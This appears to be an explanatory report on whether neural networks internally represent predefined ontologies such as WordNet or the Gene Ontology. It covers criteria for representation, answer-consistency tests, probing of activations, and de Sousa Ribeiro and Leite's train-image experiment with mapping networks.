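# Do neural networks internally represent predefined ontologies, and how can this be tested?

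## What it means for a network to represent an ontology

In computer science, an ontology is an explicit, hand-written list of a domain's concepts and the relations and rules that hold among them, such as "every bird is an animal" and "no bird is a mammal". A neural network is not given such a list. It is a program with a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the program does well at a task, such as labelling pictures or predicting the next word of a text. Networks trained this way still handle tasks involving birds and mammals competently. The question is whether something like the hand-written structure has formed inside them, and how to test this.

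Experimenters can often read from a network's internal state whether an input falls under a given concept, and changing this state sometimes changes the output in the way we would expect from the concept. Nobody has yet shown that a network encodes a whole ontology, including its rules, and reasons with it. The question is difficult partly because researchers use "represent" to mean several different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

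### What an ontology contains

An ontology is usually defined, following Gruber (1993) in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, as a formal specification of a conceptualization, which is a way of dividing a domain into things and relations. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) lists the parts of an ontology, using a university as its example. Concepts are kinds, such as Person or Researcher, and individuals are the particular things that fall under them. The core relation is is-a, also called subsumption or hypernymy, which links a narrower concept to a broader one and so arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. Other relations include supervision and collaboration. Axioms are statements in a logical language that give the relation names meaning by excluding readings the ontology's author did not intend. For example,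 one axiom makes supervision run one way only, so that nobody can supervise their own supervisor, and another makes collaboration mutual.

Many ontologies use a description logic, one of a family of logics designed to keep automated reasoning tractable. Description logics separate general rules from facts about individuals. The rules, such as "Every researcher is a person with a PhD", go in the TBox (for "terminological"), and the facts, such as "Bob is a researcher", go in the ABox (for "assertional").

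A much smaller ontology will serve as the running example from here on. It has five concepts (animal, mammal, bird, dolphin, shark) and a TBox of five axioms:

- Every mammal is an animal.
- Every bird is an animal.
- Every shark is an animal.
- Every dolphin is a mammal.
- No bird is a mammal.

Four of these are is-a links, which logicians write in the form Dolphin ⊑ Mammal. The last is a disjointness axiom, Bird ⊓ Mammal ⊑ ⊥, which means that nothing is both a bird and a mammal. If we add the ABox fact that Flo is a dolphin, a reasoning program can derive that she is a mammal and an animal, and that she is not a bird. It cannot derive that sharks are not mammals. This is true, but the five axioms do not imply it, and description logics do not treat unstated claims as false. A tester who wants to penalize a network for calling a shark a mammal must first add an axiom that sharks are not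 mammals.

Things that resemble each other usually have similar is-a links, and the example includes the dolphin and the shark because they are an exception. They look alike, live in the same place and presumably appear in similar sentences, but the taxonomy classifies only the dolphin as a mammal.

Real ontologies differ in how much logic they contain. WordNet (Miller, 1995) groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each meaning, and links the sets. In 1995 it had more than 90,000 word senses and 116,000 links. Its is-a relation is transitive, so if a sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree, and a tree is a plant, then a sugar maple is a plant. Most noun sets have a single broader set above them, so the hierarchy is close to a tree structure. However, WordNet's units are meanings, while a language model receives words. "Leaf" has three noun entries in WordNet (the plant organ,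 the sheet of paper, and the hinged section of a table), so anyone testing a model must decide which one the model's state for "leaf" should match. A more serious limitation is that Miller's list of relations does not include disjointness. WordNet pairs opposites such as wet and dry, but it has no way to record that no bird is a mammal. A network that matched WordNet perfectly would therefore have matched a hierarchy and few other rules.

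The Gene Ontology, which biologists use to describe what genes do, has more of the components of a full ontology. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, count 39,906 terms in three branches: molecular functions, parts of the cell, and biological processes. *Advances in gene ontology utilization improve statistical power of annotation enrichment* traces one long is-a chain from "connective tissue development" through "tissue development" and "anatomical structure development" up to "developmental process". Is-a links stay within a branch, but other relations, such as "regulates", cross between branches. Curators also attach terms to particular gene products, the proteins and RNA molecules that genes encode. These annotations are roughly equivalent to an ABox, and over 1.1 million of them rest on direct experimental evidence. *The Gene Ontology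 Resource* explains that many terms also have logical definitions, from which a reasoning program can infer links.

### Activations

A network consists of layers of units. Roughly speaking, each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

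A layer of 1,000 units turns a photograph into a list of 1,000 numbers, called a vector. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the usual picture, in which each unit is one axis of a space and the vector is a point in that space. The step from one point to another has a length and a direction. In a language model, the input is a string of word-pieces, and each layer holds one vector for every word-piece. The model turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next word-piece.

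De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) note in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* that activation vectors have no obvious declarative meaning, so somebody has to link them to human concepts. They did this with "mapping networks", small classifiers that each predict one ontology concept from the activations. Such classifiers are generally called probes.

A network's activations are computed for one input at a time. When an image network processes a photograph of Flo the dolphin, its activations may encode an ABox-style fact, that the thing pictured is a mammal. The TBox rule that every dolphin is a mammal concerns all dolphins, so evidence that the network represents it has to come from patterns across many inputs or from the weights. The distinction is less clear in language models, because their input is often just the word "dolphin", which names the concept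 rather than a particular dolphin.

### Four claims

"The network represents the ontology" can mean at least four things, here in order of rising strength.

1. Membership: the activations encode whether an input falls under each single concept. "Encode" means that some reader can recover the answer from the activations, whether or not the network itself ever does.
2. Relations: the activations also encode how the concepts stand to one another, above all the is-a links.
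3. Use: the network uses these concepts and links, so that changing them inside the network changes the output in the way they predict.
4. Axioms: the inferences that the network draws with them respect the rules of the ontology.

A network can represent membership in each concept without representing the relations between concepts. Suppose one probe reads "mammal" from the activations without error and another reads "animal" without error. Every input that passes the mammal probe will then pass the animal probe. The tester's labels guarantee this result, since every example labelled "mammal" is also labelled "animal", so it isn't evidence that the network encodes "every mammal is an animal". The network could still represent the two concepts as unrelated facts. Evidence for the relations claim must come from a pattern that the labels don't guarantee. For instance, the same geometric relation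 might link dolphin to mammal and bird to animal, but not dolphin to bird.

Even if such a geometry exists, the network might not use it. Williams borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and there may be a way to pair them with objects so that their shades match a relation among the objects. No process in the brain reacts to the colour of neurons, so the match has no effect on what the brain does. Similarly, a network's vectors might form a tree while its answer to "do dolphins breathe air?" comes from a stored association between dolphins and blowholes. Moving the dolphin vector out of the mammal part of the tree would then not change the answer.

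A network may also use an ontology's concepts but violate its axioms. For example, it might treat a bat as a bird when the question is about wings and as a mammal when the question is about milk. Each concept would shape the answer sensibly, but nothing would prevent both from applying at once. A bat can resemble both birds and mammals to some degree, but under the disjointness axiom nothing can be both.

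Correct answers alone do not establish the axioms claim either. Five concepts give only twenty-five questions of the form "is every X a Y?", and a list of stored answers would cover them all. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls this kind of mechanism a look-up table and points out that it fails on cases outside the table, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. The axioms claim is therefore about new cases and how the network processes them internally.

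Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, found support for some such claims but not others. They generated images in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax", each defined by a layout, a shape and a style of outline, and ran four tests on five image networks. The models did well on the first three. The first checked whether predictions followed the visual features that define the class. The second checked whether a probe could find the same concept in every instance of it, including instances from classes it had not trained on. The third checked whether the other concepts stayed readable when one was deleted from the internal state. The models fell short on the fourth test, which checked whether deleting a concept spoiled exactly those predictions that depend on it. This may be partly due to the deletion method, which removed only information that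 a linear classifier can read, and the main results come from removing a single direction. The experiment therefore shows that the concepts are readable and separable, but does not settle whether the models use them.

### When a state counts as a representation

Philosophers have spent decades on what separates a representation from a mere trace, and their conditions match the four claims fairly well. Machine learning practitioners use the word much more loosely, for any intermediate activation, as Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In that sense, the answer to this report's question would be trivial. Carrying information is also not enough to make something a representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though no system treats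 them as being about age.

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and a way to test each. The first is information. Write Z for the property (mammal or not) and h for the activation vector. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left once h is known. If half the animals in a test set are mammals, H(Z) is one bit. If the activations settle the matter every time, nothing is left over and they carry the full bit. A probe gives a bound on this quantity, because its expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can never be lower than H(Z | h). A low error thus guarantees that the information is there. A high error guarantees nothing, since a better probe might have found it.

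Her next criterion, use, requires the system to draw on this information to perform its task. The test is an intervention that edits the activations during a run to remove only their information about Z. The output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If an edit removes only the information about singular and plural, the two should end up near 50% each. If the model instead gives 99% to "was", the edit has damaged something else.

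A state must also be able to misrepresent. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) observes that a representation can be false and still be a representation, whereas information cannot be false. Suppose the later layers of a network process a dolphin as a non-mammal. On Harding's account, the state misrepresents the dolphin if correcting the state, while holding everything else fixed, improves the network's answer. A network with no state for "mammal" could fail on the same question without misrepresenting anything.

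Yetman accepts most of this but makes two objections. He holds that four conditions are together sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He leaves open whether each is necessary. His first objection is that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets between any two points in the city, and calling it a representation for only one journey would discard most of what it explains. Second, he sees no reason to make the possibility of misrepresentation a criterion, because a map's accuracy can differ from how well it guides its user. A map with only the highways correct works well for a driver who stays on them, and an accurate map held upside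 down reliably leads its user astray.

The objection about tasks seems right for ontologies. "Mammal" is supposed to matter for breathing, milk and ancestry alike, so a state that mattered for only one of these would be a poor candidate for the concept. The highway map is a less convincing reason to drop the condition about error. It shows that a false representation can go unnoticed when the test never leaves the highways, but a tester can choose questions that would reveal the error, such as the one about the dolphin.

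Harding also raises the problem that properties are often correlated. Most familiar mammals have fur and live on land, so a state that seems to represent "mammal" may really represent "furry" or "land animal". Testing on inputs where these properties separate can sometimes show which one the state represents. Dolphins and sharks, for example, both lack fur and live in water, but only dolphins are mammals. Where no such inputs exist, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which property the network represents.

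These criteria concern single properties, but an ontology consists mostly of relations, so structural correspondence, which Williams discusses, fits it better. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. With enough states and enough freedom in the pairing, one can find a correspondence to almost anything. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the relations among the outside things.

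Williams also warns that the layout of a language model's vectors may resemble the world only because it resembles the statistics of text, which in turn resemble the world. The vectors for "dolphin" and "mammal" may lie close together because writers mention the two together, and the model may be using that pattern rather than a taxonomy. Evidence that relations between vectors affect what a model does is encouraging but mixed. In one study that Williams discusses, adding a single fixed vector changed a country to its capital, such as Poland to Warsaw and China to Beijing, but had no effect in 37% of cases.

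A network's success can be judged by whether it describes the world correctly or by whether it predicts what people write. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków tomorrow and most people had not yet heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about geography but right about what people write. The same distinction matters for an ontology of animals, which is about the animals themselves. Whether a text-trained network can be wrong about animals, or only about sentences, depends on which of the two tasks we take it to be performing, and philosophers have not settled that.

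### Why "predefined" matters

In all of this, the tester supplies the concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite draw an analogy with geometry. Someone can understand a geometric phenomenon before learning about coordinates, and later explain it in Cartesian or polar coordinates, depending on which they learned. Both explanations are meaningful, but probably neither literally describes how the person first understood it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite accept this because they want justifications that people can follow, but it is a real limitation for finding out what is inside the network.

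A network might sort animals by habitat and body plan and have no state of its own for "mammal". A probe could still score well by combining warm blood, lungs and a few other properties. That score would show that the concept can be recovered from the network's own divisions, but not that it is one of them. A low score is just as ambiguous, since the network might have an orderly hierarchy that nobody has written down, built on properties that Harding calls "alien" because they do not reduce to existing human concepts at first glance.

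The ontology itself also changes. Aleksander and colleagues report that the Gene Ontology gained 768 terms and withdrew 4,173, about a tenth of the total, between November 2022 and July 2025. Some of the withdrawn terms were redundant, and others described the results of experiments on cells instead of normal biological processes. A network that failed to encode one of those terms in 2022 would have scored lower for lacking a distinction that the curators later dropped. Any result therefore holds for one version of one ontology, and it is more informative when compared with the score for a rival grouping, such as one that sorts animals by habitat and puts dolphins with sharks.

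## What a network's answers can show

The simplest way to test a network for an ontology is to ask it questions. A language model can answer "Is a dolphin a mammal?" without the tester seeing its activations, so this method works even when a model's owner keeps its internals private. One right answer is weak evidence, since many web pages state that dolphins are mammals. But an ontology constrains which answers can go together, and a tester can check whether the network's answers satisfy those constraints.

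### From axioms to questions

Each kind of rule in the animal example yields a small set of questions and a combination of answers that the rule forbids.

| Rule | Questions | Forbidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Is a dolphin a mammal? Is a mammal an animal? Is a dolphin an animal? | yes, yes, no |
| Inheritance | Is a dolphin a mammal? Do all mammals breathe air? Do dolphins breathe air? | yes, yes, no |
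| Disjointness | Is a dolphin a mammal? Is a dolphin a bird? | yes, yes |

The last question in each row is the conclusion, and the ones before it are the premises. The violation rate is then

violations ÷ sets in which the network accepts every premise.

Suppose a network accepts both premises in 160 of 200 transitivity sets and gives the forbidden third answer in 24 of those 160. Its violation rate is 24/160, or 15%. Dividing by all 200 sets would give 12%, but a network could then lower its rate by denying premises.

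A low violation rate on one rule can be an artefact. A network that answers "yes" at random 90% of the time will violate transitivity in only 10% of the question sets where the rule applies, but it will violate disjointness in 90% of them. The tester therefore needs questions whose right answer is "no". A network can also get some answers from names alone, since "blackbird" contains "bird". In *Neural Semantic Parsing with Extremely Rich Symbolic Meaning Representations*, Zhang, Bouma and Bos (2024) argue that copying from the input inflates the scores of programs that translate sentences into logical form. Copying could inflate scores on these questions too.

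Networks do sometimes give answers that violate an ontology. The 2025 survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* gives the example of Macaw, an older question-answering model that answered "yes" to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but "no" to "Does a sparrow have feet?".

A network can be consistent and still disagree with the ontology. For example, it might classify dolphins as fish and conclude that they breathe through gills. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. A tester should report scores for both consistency and agreement with the ontology.

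Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, combine the two. Their benchmark describes a scene in words and asks, for example, whether it contains a dog. It then replaces "dog" with broader terms such as "canine" and "mammal". A model gets credit for an item only if it answers the question correctly and also answers four versions with unrelated concepts correctly, so coin-flipping would earn credit once in 32 tries. Writing c = 1 for an item with credit and c = 0 otherwise, they define hierarchical consistency over N starting items as

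HC = (1/N) Σᵢ c(Xᵢ) Πⱼ c(Xᵢⱼ),

where Xᵢ is the original item and the Xᵢⱼ are its versions with broader terms. One error anywhere in a chain costs the whole chain. This is harsh on long chains, since a model that is right 95% of the time at each of five levels, with independent errors, scores only 77%. A low score can therefore come from scattered slips as well as from a missing link, and the tester has to look at where the errors fall.

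### Memorised facts and inferences

A network that had memorised every answer would pass all these tests. To rule out memorisation, researchers test the network on conclusions it cannot have read. In an early attempt, *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (Kassner, Krojer and Schütze, 2020) used synthetic facts and found that models seemed to learn some symbolic rules but struggled with others, including two-step inferences.

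In *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested models' memory of ontologies separately from their ability to make inferences with them. They mainly studied BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models that fill in blanks, using classes from DBpedia, an ontology based on Wikipedia. In the memory test, a model completed sentences such as "Person is a particular ___". At best, a model's first answer was a correct broader class 37.9% of the time, compared with 8.1% for a baseline that guessed frequent answers.

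The inference test replaced the names of individuals with made-up words. If X is a person and a person is an animal, the correct inference is that X is an animal. The general premise, "a person is an animal", was sometimes in the prompt, sometimes only memorised by the model (as judged by the first test), and sometimes neither. BERT and RoBERTa did better with a memorised premise than with none, but far from perfectly. Stating the premise in the prompt helped a lot, though Wu and colleagues point out that the premise contains the answer, so the models may merely have repeated a word from the prompt.

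They also ran a smaller test in which ChatGPT had to pick the conclusion from 20 options. It was right 97.1% of the time when the prompt stated the general premise, 82.8% when the model had only memorised the premise, and 13.5% when the premise was neither stated nor memorised. So ChatGPT's conclusions about new individuals depended heavily on whether it had the relevant class fact. Applying a rule would produce this pattern, but so would a bare association. If the model simply associates "person" with "animal", it will get both the memory question and the inference question right, and without that association it will get both wrong.

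That explanation is harder to sustain when the questions use an invented property, because no training text could have linked it to the things being asked about. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?". In half of the 4,032 pairs, one thing was a kind of the other, as a robin is a kind of bird. The other half had no such relation and included both similar and dissimilar things. The models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered in line with the taxonomy 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

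However, the models also relied on similarity. Their tendency to answer "yes" correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with a similarity measure derived from human judgments. On that measure a bee is closer to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82), so a model that used similarity alone would extend a property of birds to bees before penguins. On average the models still favoured "yes" for true pairs of low similarity, so they did not rely on similarity alone. But their answers varied with similarity, whereas in an ontology a penguin inherits the properties of birds as fully as a robin does.

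Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented the entities as well. They arranged eight made-up names in a three-level tree and further trained existing language models on sentences stating each name's properties. No sentence mentioned the categories, which could be inferred only from the properties that names shared. The same training batches also included sentences that gave one further property to a single name. For that name's nearest neighbour in the tree, the models came to assign this property a higher probability than comparison properties learned for more distant names. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties, the difference disappeared.

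With the same amount of data, larger models showed a smaller difference, and in the one model family the researchers checked, they also memorised individual facts faster. A large model's good answers about familiar animals may therefore depend more on memorised facts than a small model's do. However, the test measures a looser kind of inference than an ontology contains. "Every dolphin is a mammal" lets us pass a property from mammals to dolphins, but not from dolphins to whales.

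### Scores on existing ontologies

Tests on real taxonomies give very uneven results. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, gave models the name of a species and asked them to choose its classification at each higher level from the correct answer and three similar wrong ones. On a taxonomy of 200 birds, the language component of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, got the whole path right for 63.86% of species. If its errors were independent, this would correspond to about 86% accuracy at each of the three levels above species. GPT-4o scored 98.81% on the birds but only 42.31% on a hierarchy of artefacts taken from WordNet, possibly because biologists' classifications appear in the same form in many texts, while the way WordNet sorts artefacts is largely unique to WordNet.

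Questions that require inference are harder, but how much harder depends on the relation. In *OntoURL*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts that 40 ontologies state outright and on facts that a reasoning program derived from them. The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 92.6% on stated relations between classes and 92.1% on derived ones. When asked which class an individual belongs to, it scored 92.6% on stated facts but 77.5% on derived ones. On true-or-false questions in description logic, it scored 68.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

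The 92.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a fact that is only implicit in the ontology can be explicit in the training text. For example, an ontology may state only that a basenji is a dog and that a dog is a canid, but the model's training text may well include the statement that basenjis are canids.

Rules other than is-a seem to be harder still. In *Ontology Learning with LLMs*, Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models to identify the axioms of nine mid-sized ontologies. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of proposed axioms that are right with the share of existing axioms found. For is-a links, F1 was 0.642 on an ontology of people and their relationships but 0.218 on one about music. According to *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026), recent research shows that models do significantly better on is-a links than on disjointness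 or on rules about what a relation can connect. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which penalises true axioms that the ontology doesn't list. The music ontology, for example, has 60 classes but lists only two disjointness axioms.

Networks also make errors when an answer requires a chain of inference. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Mistral 7B on "proper subset", which follows the same logic as is-a between distinct classes. The model was right 83% of the time on the rule that nothing is a proper subset of itself, but performed at chance on transitivity. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested complete derivations of is-a links from medical, biological and food ontologies. The score was 80.3% on the original questions and 32.4% on a hard set. Only about half of the answers on the hard set were in the required format, so some of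 the drop may be due to formatting rather than logic.

None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. Higher scores would still leave it unclear whether a model had stored the answers or inferred them, since stronger models have usually also been trained on more text.

### From answers to concepts

Lovering and Pavlick's experiment with invented image classes shows that nearly perfect answers can still leave much unresolved about what a network represents. They took their tests from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts apply to things in the world, serve as parts of other concepts, and act as causes in thinking. One invented class, the "dax", is defined as an image of ovals in a horizontal layout with clean outlines. Every dax is therefore oval, which is a small is-a link.

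Of Lovering and Pavlick's four tests, only the groundedness test relies on answers alone. It used images that differed in just one defining feature, and the networks named about 98% correctly. Lovering and Pavlick then made colour a misleading clue by giving 99% of the training images in each class the same colour. On test images without this pattern, networks that had already been trained on other images still scored about 75%, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

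The networks also largely passed the two probe-based tests, which measured reusability and modularity. A probe trained on a feature such as "horizontal" in only one class detected it in other classes about 75% of the time, and more often when trained on many classes.

The networks failed the causality test, in which the researchers deleted one feature and checked the class labels. A "slup" differs from a "dax" only in layout, so a network that has lost its layout information should confuse the two but still tell a "dax" from a "blick", which differs in shape. But after the deletion, the networks still distinguished layouts far better than chance. Deleting more information damaged the other features as well.

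Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might hold "dax" as a separate unit alongside "oval" and "horizontal", and label images using that unit alone. It would then answer correctly about both daxes and ovals without building one concept from the other. They also looked for signs that the networks assemble "dax" from its parts across layers. The parts became readable in earlier layers than the whole, but on individual images the errors in the parts mostly did not match the errors in the whole until the final layer. They call this result inconclusive. The failed test is also inconclusive because of the limits of the deletion method.

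### When answers and activations disagree

A network's correct answers can suggest that it represents more of an ontology than it does. A language model trained on many textbooks may complete "dolphins belong to the class" with "Mammalia" by recalling memorized text, even though its activations group dolphins with sharks in every other task. Direct questions about which class dolphins belong to would not reveal that grouping.

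Qin and colleagues compared seven text-only models with versions further trained on images. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well on questions like "Is it true that a cat is an animal?". But when the models had to use such facts to answer questions about a described scene, the image-trained version did better in six of the seven pairs. The direct questions had mostly missed this difference in how well the models could apply what they knew.

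A network's answers can also understate how much of a taxonomy it represents. Tan and colleagues trained probes on the activations that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language component produced for plant names. In the deeper layers, the probes recovered the whole taxonomic path almost perfectly, while the model's own answers gave the correct path for only 64.21% of species. The probes learned from labelled examples, so some of the taxonomy may have come from the labels. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, made mistakes when classifying 26 animals, yet the internal components that affected its answers were generally nested by taxonomic rank.

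The wording of a question is one reason for such mismatches. In the memory test by Wu and colleagues, one BERT model named a correct broader class first in 15.1% of cases with a hand-written prompt and in 37.9% with a prompt tuned on a few examples, although the model's knowledge was the same both times. Newer models are also sensitive to how a question is posed. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compared answers to questions with answers to equivalent questions broken into steps. On one benchmark, the two answers agreed only 59.7% of the time, even for the most accurate models.

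A tester can reduce this problem by asking each question in several wordings and counting only the violations that persist. But Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* that tests of output do not reveal the mechanism that produces an answer. Rewording the questions would not uncover a relation that the network encodes but that never affects its answers.

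## Reading an ontology's concepts out of activations

A network's activations can carry distinctions that its answers do not reveal, and researchers look for these distinctions with probes. To test for the concept "mammal", a researcher collects photographs of animals, labels each one as showing a mammal or not, runs them all through the trained network, and records the vector h that one layer produces for each photograph. The network's weights stay fixed. The probe then learns to predict the label from h alone. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

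p = σ(w · h + b).

w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the animal is a mammal. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. A nonlinear probe adds one or more layers of its own units between h and p. The researcher scores the probe on new photographs. If half of them show mammals, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

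A linear probe also supplies a direction, w, along which moving h raises p fastest. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) calls such a direction a concept activation vector and uses it to measure how sensitive a network's output is to the concept. For "mammal" and "dolphin", the method checks whether a tiny step in the "mammal" direction raises the network's score for "dolphin". If it does for 90 of 100 dolphin photographs, the result is 0.9. Repeating the test with directions learned from random sets of images shows what result to expect by chance. This method tells us more about the network than a probe's accuracy does, because it measures an effect on the network's output. However, the direction may also capture anything else that separates the mammals from the other images, such as fur.

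### The trains experiment

One of the most direct attempts to read an ontology out of a network is the 2021 experiment by de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, who call their probes mapping networks. They worked with generated pictures of trains that varied in the number, size and shape of the wagons and in the geometric shapes drawn inside them. Their ontology describes a passenger car as a wagon with at least one circle inside, and a freight wagon as one that contains other shapes. It then builds kinds of train from these parts. For example, a train with a passenger car and a reinforced car (one with two walls on each side) is a war train. At the top of the ontology are three types:

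- Type A is a war train or an empty train.
- Type B is a passenger train or a long freight train.
- Type C is a rural train or a mixed train.

The researchers trained three image networks, one for each type of train, on 25,000 images each. They labeled each image only by whether its train belonged to that network's type. Each network reached about 99% accuracy on 10,000 further images. The researchers did not give any network the label "war train" or any of the ontology's axioms.

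They then tried to read eleven concepts from each network. A mapping network took roughly 10,500 activations from the image network's final layers as input. It was either a single unit, which amounts to a linear probe, or a small nonlinear network with layers of 10, 5 and 1 units. They trained it on 800 labelled images, used another 200 to choose between versions, and tested it on 1,000.

The hypothesis was that a network encodes the concepts that matter for its task. To make "matter" precise, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite define relevance by what the ontology allows us to infer. Given a TBox T, concept C₁ is relevant to concept C₂ if there is some set of facts A about an individual x for which all of these hold:

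- (T, A) ⊭ C₂(x)
- (T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊨ C₂(x)
- (T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊭ ⊥

The symbol ⊨ means "implies", and A may contain only simple facts and their negations. In words, A alone does not imply that x is a C₂, but adding that x is a C₁ makes A imply it without causing a contradiction. Without the last condition, any concept that contradicted A would count as relevant, because a contradiction implies everything. For example, "freight train" is relevant to type B. If A contains only the fact that x is a long train, it does not imply that x is type B. Adding that x is a freight train makes A imply it, because long freight trains are type B. A concept is relevant to a network if it is relevant to the concept that the network's output stands for.

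As written, this definition covers only concepts whose presence supports the conclusion. In the animal example, "bird" is not relevant to "mammal", even though knowing that something is a bird tells us it is not a mammal. A network trained to recognise mammals might well benefit from encoding "bird". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite seem to apply the definition more loosely than they state it, since they treat "has a long wagon" as relevant to type C, whose description mentions long wagons only to exclude them.

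The mapping networks typically read relevant concepts best. For the four relevant concepts they read most accurately in each network, accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 99.5%. They could not read "has an open-roof car", which is relevant to none of the types, from any of the three networks. Open roofs are visible in the pictures, and the mapping networks for this concept had the same designs and number of examples as the others, so the failure suggests that a mapping network cannot learn just any visible property from an image network's activations. The same concept was also easier to read from a network whose task required it. "Has a reinforced car", for example, was read most accurately from the type A network. All three networks were given the same pictures, so the difference must come from the networks themselves.

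There were exceptions in both directions. "Has a long wagon" was relevant to type B but harder to read from the type B network, which the researchers attribute to the concept being redundant once the network has learned "long train" and "passenger train". "Long train" was readable from the type C network, although it is not relevant to type C. Most type C images in the dataset happened to show long trains, so length was a useful clue. A tester who had only the probe's score might conclude that the network had learned part of the ontology, when the link between "long train" and type C was an accident of the training images.

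Relevant concepts have another advantage because they tend to correlate with the network's output. Suppose half the test images show war trains, which are all type A, and a fifth of the rest are type A for other reasons. A probe that uses only the network's output, and labels every type A train a war train, will be right about all the war trains and four fifths of the others. Its accuracy will be 90%, even if the network does not distinguish war trains from empty trains. A stricter test would use only images of type A, since the output does not help the probe identify the war trains among them.

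### What the mapping networks respond to

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite checked whether the mapping networks had picked up the intended concepts by sliding a grey square across each picture and recording how the output changed as it moved. In one picture, the output for "passenger car" dropped when the square covered the wagon with a circle in it. In another, which had two long wagons, the output for "long wagon" dropped only when the square partly covered both. The researchers inspected 1,200 of the resulting occlusion maps by eye and judged that they made sense for 94% of the images. The mapping networks therefore respond to the right parts of the picture, but the maps do not show whether the image network's own answer depends on the concept.

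The researchers also searched for the smallest set of activations that a concept could still be read from, by repeatedly discarding the 20% that mattered least. They could read "war train" from 4 activations instead of 10,480, and accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.3%. "Empty train" needed only 2, but "has a freight wagon" needed 2,374 in the type B network. The small sets are some of the better evidence that a network's own divisions can match the ontology's, because a classifier with four inputs has few clues to combine into a concept. The freight wagon result shows that the divisions don't match for every concept.

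Finally, they used the ontology to produce logical justifications of the networks' outputs. A justification is a minimal set of axioms and facts that together imply the output, where the facts come from the mapping networks. For one picture, the mapping networks classified the train as both a long train and a freight train. In the ontology, a train that is both is a long freight train, and long freight trains are type B, which was the network's answer. A justification was correct if it used only concepts that the mapping networks had identified correctly. With the type A network, all of an image's justifications were correct for 85.5% of images, compared with 94.2% for type B and 90.6% for type C. This partly answers the worry about verdicts, because all of the images belonged to the type in question, and a mapping network that merely repeated "type A" would have classified the empty trains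 as war trains.

However, these justifications are little evidence of whether the network itself follows the axioms, because the axioms came from the ontology and a reasoning program combined them. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that a justification may not reflect how the network reaches its output.

Later work from the same group dropped the assumption that the axioms are known in advance. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, gave the outputs of mapping networks to a program that searches for logical rules. According to Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' slides, *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, the rules it found matched the image networks' outputs 98.7% to 99.7% of the time. For type A, the program recovered the ontology's own definition, "war train or empty train". For type B, it added a condition to the ontology's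 definition that excludes empty trains. When the program received only concepts about wagons, agreement for type A fell to 94.6% and varied widely between runs.

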